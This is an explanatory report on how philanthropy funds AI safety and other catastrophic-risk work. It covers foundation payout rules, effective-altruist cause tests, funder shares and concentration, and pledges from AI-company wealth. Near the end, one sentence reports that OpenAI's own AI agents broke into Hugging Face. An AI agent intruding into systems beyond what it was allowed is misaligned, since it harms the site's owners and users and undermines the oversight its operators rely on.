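# Philanthropic funding of AI risk and other emerging-technology risks beyond effective altruism

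## How foundations give, and what lies beyond effective altruism

Philanthropic funding of AI risk is private money given to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for technical research and policy work, together called AI safety, and for training people to do this work. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or harm people on a global scale, and an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Most of the money for AI safety has come from a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Large general-purpose foundations, such as Ford, MacArthur and Carnegie, give little to AI safety. When they fund work on AI, it is usually public-interest AI, which deals with AI's effects on jobs, rights, democracy,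 education and culture.

### How a private foundation works

A private foundation usually begins with one fortune. The founder gives it money or shares, which it invests as an endowment to pay for grants year after year. The Ford Foundation grew from gifts and bequests by Edsel and Henry Ford, according to Mission Investors Exchange's profile *Ford Foundation*, and has its own board and no tie to the car company. It reports an endowment of $16 billion and grants of about $500 million a year.

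American law requires a private foundation to spend roughly five percent of its endowment every year, so that it cannot invest its gifts forever without spending anything on charity. According to the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, the foundation takes the average market value of its investments over twelve months, subtracts 1.5% for the cash it needs to operate, takes five percent of the rest, and then deducts the tax it paid on its investment income. With $1 million invested and $1,000 paid in tax, the minimum is $48,250. The foundation has until the end of the following tax year to spend this amount, and it pays a penalty of 30% of any shortfall. It can count any excess towards its minimum for up to five years.

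Grants make up most of what foundations spend, but reasonable administrative costs, charitable work the foundation does itself and certain charitable investments also count toward the required minimum. Five percent of Ford's $16 billion is $800 million, well above $500 million, but these round numbers need not conflict with the rule, because other spending and excess spending from earlier years can fill such a gap. The law also uses average assets over the year, while Ford gives a single figure. For a cause seeking donors, it matters more that the rule sets how much a foundation must spend but leaves the purpose almost entirely to the board.

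The Ford Foundation's *Board of Trustees* explains that the board, which has 17 members, has delegated grant approval to the president and senior staff. The trustees sit on committees that help design each programme's strategy and review approved grants at three meetings a year. A programme area is a standing field of work, such as education or human rights, with its own staff. Its programme officers find, assess and recommend grants, of which Ford makes about 1,400 a year. The foundation's *How we make grants* describes these officers as experts with years of experience and deep ties to the communities they work with. An applicant therefore deals mostly with a specialist in an existing field, and someone whose subject falls outside those fields has no obvious person to write to.

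Foundations also run programmes with an end date. In 2016 the Ford Foundation began BUILD, a five-year, $1 billion initiative. The endowment behind such a programme may last indefinitely if its investments earn enough to cover the payout and inflation, but when the programme closes, its grantees have to find other money or a place in a later programme.

### Other ways to give

In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. An individual donor can make a gift like that after one conversation, without a strategy document or a committee, and can just as easily never make another.

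Many wealthy people give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the charity legally controls the money once the donor has paid it in, but the donor can still advise on how to invest and distribute it. The charity nearly always follows this advice. No law sets a minimum yearly payout for each account. The money is hard to trace because the charity's public filings do not link a grant to the person who suggested it.

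In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and one team decides which grants to make. Donors choose only the field and the team. This suits someone who cares about an issue such as pandemics but has neither the time nor the knowledge to compare laboratories and think tanks.

The last form is a company set up for giving, usually a limited liability company (LLC). The best-known example is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg set up in 2015. An LLC can use the same funds to make grants, buy stakes in businesses and pay for political advocacy. Unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum amount each year or publish its grants. However, its owners get a tax deduction only when the money goes on to a charity, not when they move it into the company.

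A single donor can use several of these forms at once, as Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, does. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *Our Structure*, the grants it recommends come from a public charity, donor-advised funds, an organisation that may engage in politics, and Good Ventures, the private foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving LLC employs the people who investigate and recommend grants but makes none itself. Readers can therefore infer rather little about a donor's thinking from its legal form.

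### Effective altruism and its tests for a cause

A group of Oxford academics coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011. Campos and Schiff trace the movement to utilitarian moral philosophy, which judges acts by how much they improve lives, and to an interest in making charity more efficient. Much of its reasoning is counterfactual. If ten teams are already pursuing a line of research, funding an eleventh may change very little, even if that team is excellent, because another team would probably have found the same result.

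The same reasoning shapes the three usual tests for a cause, which the entry *Coefficient Giving* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists among the organisation's criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem gets from others, on the theory that the first donors find the best opportunities still unfunded. Tractability is the chance that more money would produce real progress. A cause does well when it scores high on all three, so an enormous problem on which governments already spend billions can rank below a smaller one that nobody works on.

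Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) was an early use of the tests, a brief investigation into whether a philanthropist should fund work on such risks as a group. The staff thought the risks important because the expected harm was substantial, but said they knew of no reliable estimate of its size. The subject was plainly neglected, since only a few small organisations worked on it as a whole and the two largest had budgets of about $1.1 million each. The staff could say almost nothing about tractability, and wrote that they had no good sense of which projects would work best. A field can clearly attract this kind of donor even when there is little evidence on one of the tests.

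How much extinction risk matters depends heavily on whether future people count. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only extinction also removes everyone who might have lived later. Some philosophers disagree, holding that it is no loss if possible people never come to exist, and the economist William Nordhaus has argued that valuing future generations so highly would demand unacceptable sacrifices from the living. Open Philanthropy argued that governments and companies have too little incentive to act on an unlikely disaster whose harm everyone would share, a reason that does not rest on Parfit's view and should appeal to donors with no interest in the far future.

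AI risk came to the movement from a neighbouring community. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to hasten AI that could outdo humans at any mental task, and in 2005 the institute turned to the danger that such a system might wipe out humanity. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public. Large donations came more slowly. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman, a research associate at Bostrom's institute, could name no major philanthropist who gave to catastrophic risks mainly for the sake of future generations. He said AI stood out because the effects of a nuclear winter would fade and let survivors recover, whereas an AI that had gone wrong would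 grow more capable with time. Musk's gift followed in 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, under Holden Karnofsky, began the AI programme that quickly made it the field's main grantmaker.

AI is an emerging-technology cause, that is, a charitable purpose concerned with the dangers or governance of a technology still taking shape. The danger is that people will use very capable systems to do mass harm, or that the systems will pursue ends of their own which nobody can correct. Four other causes make useful comparisons:

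- Biosecurity guards against pandemics, including those that someone might start with an engineered pathogen deadlier than anything in nature.
- Nuclear security aims to prevent a nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of millions of people through the blasts and through the famine that might follow.
- Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere, and could disturb rainfall or cause very fast warming if it stopped suddenly.
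- Climate change brings heat, floods and failed harvests, with a smaller chance of something far worse.

Nuclear weapons and climate change are hardly new, but they have a long history with the big foundations, and AI safety has almost none.

### What counts as "beyond" effective altruism

The phrase "beyond effective altruism" combines three separate questions: whose money it is, who decides where it goes, and for what reasons. The answers often differ for the same organisation, so some donors are neither wholly inside the movement nor wholly outside it.

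The Ford Foundation is clearly outside effective altruism. Its money came from a car fortune decades before the movement existed, and its own trustees and officers decide how to spend it. Its stated reason for giving is the belief that all people should be able to fulfil their potential and have their voices heard. It therefore targets the systems that stop them, which is very different from ranking problems by how much good each extra dollar would do. A mainstream foundation is one that, like Ford, is outside the movement in its source of money, its decision-makers and its reasons for giving.

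Coefficient Giving seems easy to place within effective altruism, because its money, decisions and reasons for giving all appear to lie there. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes Coefficient Giving as the foundation's outsourced staff. Tuna chairs the LLC's board, and Moskovitz sits on it.

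But Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that in the part of 2025 before its change of name. It is also turning its programmes into pooled funds that outsiders can join separately. *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that the split of money across causes may then differ somewhat from what Coefficient thinks best. A donor can join a single fund because she cares about its subject, without holding any view on effective altruism. Her money, and perhaps her reasons, then come from outside the movement, but the same people still choose the grants.

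Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they earn when they sell their companies, and runs funds they can pay into. Many of these donors have no tie to effective altruism. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* stresses its independence and offers to fill gaps where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely associated with particular actors. Different people therefore decide what to fund, but their reasons are much harder to distinguish from the movement's. Staff look for the "highest-impact" projects in the most underfunded areas, which is the language of importance and neglectedness, and they work closely with Coefficient on biosecurity. Grantees may well get a second opinion on their budgets from Founders Pledge, but probably not if their work fails the movement's tests.

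The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, fits worst of all. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing, puts its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, almost all of it a stake in that company. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity rather than a private foundation, so the five percent rule does not apply. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill defends that status in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* A private foundation with the same assets for a full year would have to spend about $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, though it only received its stake that October. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year.

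The OpenAI Foundation's money is corporate, and people from the company largely control it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of critics, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to the company's chief executive. Taylor sees the tie as an advantage, arguing in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit will be able to give. Both can be right, because a charity can grow very rich this way and still be badly placed to fund work that might slow the company down.

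The reasons are also mixed. The foundation's programmes cover disease research, jobs, community groups and "AI resilience", which includes children's safety, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Only part of that overlaps with AI safety, but some of the foundation's people have close links with effective altruism's institutions. Jacob Trefethen came to run the disease programme from Coefficient, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants to science and health. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Campos and Schiff name him with Karnofsky among the people who embodied the newer, effective-altruist approach to AI risk from 2015 onwards. Classifying donors by the source of their money would clearly put the OpenAI Foundation outside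 effective altruism, but classifying them by who makes the decisions would require a closer look at its board.

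## How much money there is and who supplies it

Philanthropic funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of the field's main funders, which warns that many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
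|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 19 | 3% | 23 | 1% |
| Total | 554 | | 1,793 | |

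The four smaller funders are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund. Both columns use a single yearly estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund ($10 million) and for the Long-Term Future Fund ($3 million).

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises very rich donors on their giving strategies and on which grants to make. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that makes for-profit investments as well as grants. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, spends most of its AI money on useful applications and on making AI more capable, and has a smaller programme for safety. Schmidt Sciences is the only funder in the 2025 column that is clearly outside effective altruism, and it supplied about 2% of the total. The outside share would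 be about 15% in 2026 if it included the OpenAI Foundation, which is hard to classify. The true share may be higher, because some of the donors who give through Longview or a pooled fund probably have no tie to effective altruism.

Coefficient Giving accounts for almost half of the expected growth. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was almost as large as its AI safety budget for all of 2024. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* put its 2025 giving to all causes at just over $1 billion, so its AI safety funding in 2026 may match what it gave to all causes the year before.

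### Why the estimates differ

Coefficient puts its 2025 funding at $351 million, while the *Bulletin* puts it at $400 million. Coefficient's figure covers technical safety, security and field-building, meaning grants that create the researchers and institutions a subject needs. The *Bulletin* added up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, so its total may include some work on other dangers. It also leaves out any grants that Coefficient did not publish.

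Timing makes a larger difference, because Coefficient reports what it commits, and a commitment can cover several years. Its renewal for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is $68 million over three years. All of that counts as a 2026 award, though the payments might come to about $23 million a year. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years. The 2026 total therefore overstates what AI safety groups will spend that year, and a drop in new awards in 2027 would not necessarily mean they had less to spend.

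Some of the 2026 entries are projections. Longview's website showed a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June, and the *Bulletin* doubled the difference to get about $350 million for the year. One unusually large gift in the spring would make that estimate far too high. The *Bulletin* also estimated that the OpenAI Foundation would give $250 million to AI safety, based only on $130 million in announced grants and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes. These two estimates make up a third of the 2026 total.

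When funders regrant money, the same dollar can be counted twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, which now makes small grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its money through Manifund. According to the *Bulletin*, this hardly affects the overall picture, which seems right for such small funders. It matters more for tracing whose money is being given. Lightcone Commons looks like a new funder in 2026, but its first money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Gifts from funders that Coefficient advises are also hard to attribute, because they could be listed under Coefficient, the donor, both or neither. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff expect about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders that Coefficient advises.

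The total also depends on what counts as AI safety. The *Bulletin* includes all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of the 89 recipient organisations to one or two causes based on its website, and puts about 86% of the roughly $34 million under AI. Counting only that share would lower the *Bulletin*'s total by about $5 million. A much wider definition would add public-interest AI, including the $500 million that mainstream foundations have promised through a coalition called Humanity AI.

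### The comparison with climate change

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropic funding to limit climate change was about $9–15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times the funding for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives about $450–750 million for AI safety and security.

This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024, everyone else must have given at least $280 million. But all the other funders in the table together gave only about $154 million in 2025, even after Longview more than doubled its giving that year. Coefficient may have used a broader definition of AI safety for the comparison, or the multiple may be imprecise. A 2024 total of around $300 million would fit the other figures better, and would make climate philanthropy 30 to 50 times as large.

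The gap has narrowed quickly since then. If climate giving has stayed within the same range, it is 16 to 27 times the 2025 total for AI safety, but only five to eight times the total expected for 2026. Two equally serious problems may need very different amounts of money, so the ratio alone cannot show that AI safety is underfunded, although Coefficient offered it as evidence of this. In a more recent post, Coefficient says its own work is limited mainly by staff time, not money.

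### How concentrated the funding is

Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from one or a few sources. A common measure is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share of the total as a fraction, s₂ is the second's, and so on for all n funders. The index is 1 if a single funder supplies everything and 0.1 if ten funders supply equal amounts. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

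In 2025 Coefficient's 72% share contributed 0.52 to the index, Longview's 11% contributed 0.01, and the other funders together contributed less than 0.01. The total is 0.54, equivalent to slightly fewer than two equal funders. The expected figures for 2026 give 0.37, or about 2.7 equal funders. The apparent diversification depends mainly on the two rough projections. If Longview moved half of what the *Bulletin* forecasts and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety, the index would be 0.56, slightly higher than in 2025.

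Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of the movement, mapped the field's funding in October 2026 and attributed about $2.034 billion of $2.879 billion, or 71%, to Coefficient. That share alone contributes 0.50 to the index. The remaining money could raise the index to at most 0.59, and only if it all came from one other funder. The map mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projected spending, so its total does not describe any single year and may count some dollars twice. Its figure for Coefficient's share agrees with the *Bulletin*'s, but both probably draw on the same public grant lists.

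Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited an earlier version of her work, which counted more than $1 billion, to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Funding is concentrated, but that does not establish his conclusion. Much of the money pays for technical research and training, and the total does not measure its effect on public opinion.

Coefficient accepts that it and Good Ventures supply a "concentrated share" of the field's money, and says that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and that by 2025 it was trying to catch up. In the meantime, the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that research. When one funder supplies 70% of the money, a mistake like this can hold back a line of work for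 a year or more.

### The wealth from AI companies

The sums in the table are tiny compared with the fortunes that AI companies have created. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes an interview in which Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports a similar estimate, at least $37 billion, from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Both figures cover giving to all causes, but even a twentieth of Berger's $40 billion would more than double the AI safety field's expected 2026 income.

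News reports tend not to distinguish between money that people have pledged, money they could spend today and money that a charity has received, though these amounts differ enormously in this field.

| Source | Pledged or held | When it becomes available | Grants so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, $130–167 billion | OpenAI's listing was still only planned in October 2026 | About $130 million by summer 2026, then $50 million in October |
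| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic, about $74 billion | No timetable | None announced |
| Anthropic staff and company match | About $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | No published total |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their shares, about $112 billion | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Recipients mostly undecided |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake shows how uncertain the first column is. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the stake at about $130 billion, while the nonprofit's tax filing listed it at $167 billion. These figures imply company valuations of $500 billion and roughly $640 billion, respectively. The $37 billion difference would fund AI safety for about 20 years at the 2026 rate. By the summer, the foundation had granted $130 million, about a thousandth of the lower valuation of its stake.

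The OpenAI Foundation's best-known programme, the People-First AI Fund, does not fund AI safety. It gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026, an average of about $307,000 each, after a first round of the same size. According to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the money is for community services, arts organisations and local journalism. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, for example, is testing AI tools to help take in new clients, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. This is public-interest AI work, but it is mostly about how charities can use the technology. The foundation responds to the suspicion that the grants promote OpenAI's products by pointing out that they are unrestricted and that recipients may use any company's tools, or none.

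Anthropic's plans are larger and newer. In October 2026 the company committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) said the company chose this structure for flexibility, and it promised that none of the fund's Anthropic shares would pay for lobbying or political donations. Its examples of spending were large gifts to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to specific groups, perhaps workers displaced by AI. Most of Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the company, which says the work has commercial as well as public value. So the fund could eventually spend tens of billions of dollars without paying for any independent AI safety work.

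Anthropic's staff may be a better prospect. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of them take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, the pledges were worth $23 billion and the match $53 billion. Anthropic pays the match in stock rather than cash, so existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. Weinberg noted in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed to investors already included the cost as an expense.

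Many of these employees know the arguments about AI risk well, and some have close ties to effective altruism. They also care about global health and animal welfare, and charities in those fields are seeking their donations. Nobody has published a breakdown of the pledges by cause.

The money pledged by Anthropic's co-founders is the least certain. Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges have no legal force, and the founders have not settled the amounts, the dates or most of the recipients. According to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one founder will make an early gift to a government savings programme for children.

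### What Anthropic's listing released

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, at $83 a share, raised a record $81 billion, but almost none of this went to people who had promised to give it away. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, based on the prospectus, that a private sale to suppliers and some extra shares brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of that after fees, largely for computing and infrastructure. Existing shareholders who sold stock received about $2 billion.

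For donors, the listing mainly created a market price and a date from which they can sell. Most holders must wait up to 180 days, though the wait may end sooner if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. The co-founders must wait up to a year, although they can sell some shares about halfway through. Even then, the money may not reach grantees, because employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, which has no payout deadline, and leave the money there.

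Anthropic has made smaller commitments in the meantime. It promised $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027, and the first $500,000 went to recipients such as a food bank and a winter shelter. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. None of these is a grant for AI safety. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes counts this as policy spending rather than charity.

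Funders also need people who can turn money into good grants. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard", said Kumar Garg, whose organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, matches donors with scientific projects. The *Bulletin* lists 70 staff working on AI safety at Coefficient and two at the OpenAI Foundation. If the 2026 estimates are right, each staff member would handle about $14 million at Coefficient and about $125 million at the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation could hire quickly or make a few very large grants, but a small team is likely to rely on organisations that other funders have already vetted.

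### More donors, but similar fortunes

The new wealth could make AI safety funding much less concentrated. If a thousand Anthropic employees each gave $1 million a year on top of the expected 2026 total, the concentration index would fall from 0.37 to 0.15. A group that Coefficient turned down would have many other people to ask, some of whom would surely disagree with Coefficient about what works. Berger welcomes this. He said in July that there was plenty of room for other organisations and that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

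But the index counts those thousand donors as independent, even though their money would all depend on the same share price. If their gifts and the OpenAI Foundation's are counted as one source, AI-company wealth, the index is 0.35, almost where it started. That grouping is too harsh in one respect, because the two companies are rivals and one could fail while the other thrived. Counting Anthropic and OpenAI separately gives 0.28. Either way, grouping the money by origin removes much of the apparent gain.

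The totals have already changed with Anthropic's share price. TechCrunch valued the company's fund, staff pledges and match at $156 billion on the first day of trading. By the close on the following Monday, the same shares were worth about $144 billion. The $12 billion paper loss was more than six times the whole field's expected giving for 2026.

Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that it will rise and fall with their market value. Her example is Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The example fits only partly, because Redwood's main backer is Coefficient, and Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook and Asana. A fall in AI shares would not necessarily take that money away, but would mostly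 reduce the expected growth in funding. Even after a 90% fall, the fund, staff pledges and match would still be worth about $14 billion, or eight years of AI safety funding at the 2026 rate, if donors chose to spend it that way. Donors who sell their shares and hold cash no longer depend on the price. The risk is greatest for groups that hire now because they expect gifts from people who cannot yet sell.

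Conflicts of interest are probably the harder problem, because they remain even when prices are high. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna had moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well. A group that depends on Anthropic wealth has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic and strict when it investigates a competitor such as OpenAI.

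Tallinn's position is similar. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical commentary, notes that he led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million, in 2021 and is an observer on its board. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. The commentary concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly, but objects that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest and that no regulator requires one. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether the funding influenced a good rating for Anthropic, and that doubt harms an honest rater as much as a biased one.

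How much the new money compromises the field depends largely on who decides where it goes. An Anthropic employee who gives shares to an independent pooled fund loses control over the grants, and the fund's staff have no obligations to the company. The Public Benefit Fund is at the other extreme, since Anthropic owns it outright. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the company's board and could in principle use that power to insist on safety. However, nearly the same people sit on both boards, so they would have to overrule their own decisions.

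## How a foundation chooses a cause, and where catastrophic risks drop out

Suppose a small nonprofit asks a mainstream foundation for $300,000 over two years to test whether new AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. At many foundations the staff recommend grants and the board decides, though Inside Philanthropy's *How Do Foundations Make Grantmaking Decisions?* stresses that the process varies a lot. According to the Kellogg School of Management, a programme officer usually reads the application, talks to the applicant or visits, writes a summary for colleagues, then prepares a fuller paper and presents it to the board. She does much the same when a grant is up for renewal.

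The best evidence on these stages comes from the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that surveys foundations and the groups they fund. Its surveys cover foundations' work in general, so their implications for a catastrophic-risk proposal mostly have to be inferred. There is little research even on ordinary causes. Shostak (2024), in *Making and measuring change in the food system*, was surprised by how little anyone knew about how foundations conceive and assess their food grants.

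### From application to renewal

A proposal first has to fit a programme the foundation already runs. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Benchmarking Program Officer Roles and Responsibilities* (2017) covers 150 officers at American foundations that give at least $5 million a year. Half worked mainly on one locality and 35% on a region, while only 5% had an international focus. Their most common subjects were education, community development, human services, health and the arts. An officer who funds schools in one state has no budget for a test that would protect people everywhere, and she can turn down the proposal without considering whether the danger is real.

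Some foundations cite poor fit as a reason for staying out of AI. Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im (2025), in *AI with Purpose*, surveyed 215 foundations and found that about 90% gave their grantees no help with using AI. About 30% of those said that such help was not a fit, for example because it lay outside their mission or focus areas. This kind of help, such as helping a charity adopt AI tools, is much closer to foundations' normal work than AI safety is, so a safety proposal would presumably do worse. A little over a third said that few or no grantees had asked for help, and a foundation that waits for requests from its existing grantees will rarely hear from an AI safety laboratory.

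A proposal that gets this far needs someone who can judge it. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found that at 62% of foundations, no staff or only a few had a solid understanding of AI. The Center for Effective Philanthropy attributes this to foundations hiring for knowledge of a subject such as health or housing rather than for technical backgrounds. The lack of expertise can be an obstacle even for a familiar grantee. When BASTA, a charity that helps first-generation college students find careers, built an AI tool, some of its funders doubted that they could vet the technology or answer their boards' questions about it. An officer assessing tests for biological weapons would need outside reviewers and would have trouble choosing them. Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety developed without the degrees, established university programmes and peer review that usually help funders tell good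 applicants from bad ones.

An officer may still like the idea enough to argue for it, and officers have influence. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey, 90% of officers said leaders accepted their recommendations often or very often. Yet only 28% felt they could take quite a bit or a lot of risk in choosing grantees. One likely explanation is that officers mostly recommend what they expect their leaders to approve, in which case many unusual proposals never reach a leader.

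A champion can also leave. Half of the officers had held their jobs for less than three years, and a field can suffer badly when its supporters leave, as nuclear security did at MacArthur. Applicants assigned to an unsympathetic officer have little recourse. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Luck of the Draw*, many foundations monitor their officers too little, partly because grantees rarely criticise their funders.

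The proposal then goes to the board. Only 52% of officers felt strongly that they and their board members were working towards the same goals, compared with 71% who felt that way about their chief executive. Most leaders in the *AI with Purpose* survey said that their boards discussed AI only occasionally or never, so some trustees would first encounter the subject in the board paper. But boards can also help. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Foundation Governance Today* (2026) draws on interviews with 31 foundation leaders, about a quarter of whom said that their board's trust had helped them in a difficult year. One said that staff could ask for money without having everything "buttoned up" first. A board like that might well approve an unusual grant if the staff believed in it.

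Trustees also want measurable goals. *Beyond the Rhetoric*, by Bolduc, Buteau and colleagues, cites a survey of trustees at 53 large foundations. The trustees thought their boards were more effective when they had clear, quantitative indicators of progress, and they most often complained that they lacked the information to assess strategy.

In practice, foundations choose more loosely than this suggests. Bolduc and colleagues interviewed the chief executive and one programme officer at each of 21 large private foundations. They counted an approach to decisions as a strategy only if it focused on the world outside the foundation and included a causal reason why the spending should achieve the goal. Nearly everyone praised strategy, but most of the approaches they described did not meet this definition. One group, whom the researchers called "charitable bankers", could describe only how they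 processed applications. A foundation may therefore ask the AI team to explain exactly how its tests would prevent a disaster, even though the foundation has no such explanation for many of its other grants.

At renewal, the team can show that it ran the tests and published the results. It cannot show that it stopped an attack.

### When success is a non-event

Campos and Schiff treat this as a basic difficulty for anyone funding work on extreme AI risks. Catastrophes are rare, and an extinction could happen only once, so funders have few or no past cases to learn from. If no catastrophe comes, they cannot tell whether their grants prevented one.

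A funder can learn little about whether a programme prevents a rare catastrophe from ten years without one. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the programme may have halved that chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if the programme does nothing, and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, if it works. A funder who began with even odds that it worked should now put the probability at 51%. Results are much easier to measure for river pollution, where a funder can sample the water, and for malaria. If bed nets halve the number of cases in a district that normally has 1,000 a year, the funder can see the change within a year or two and compare it with districts that got no nets.

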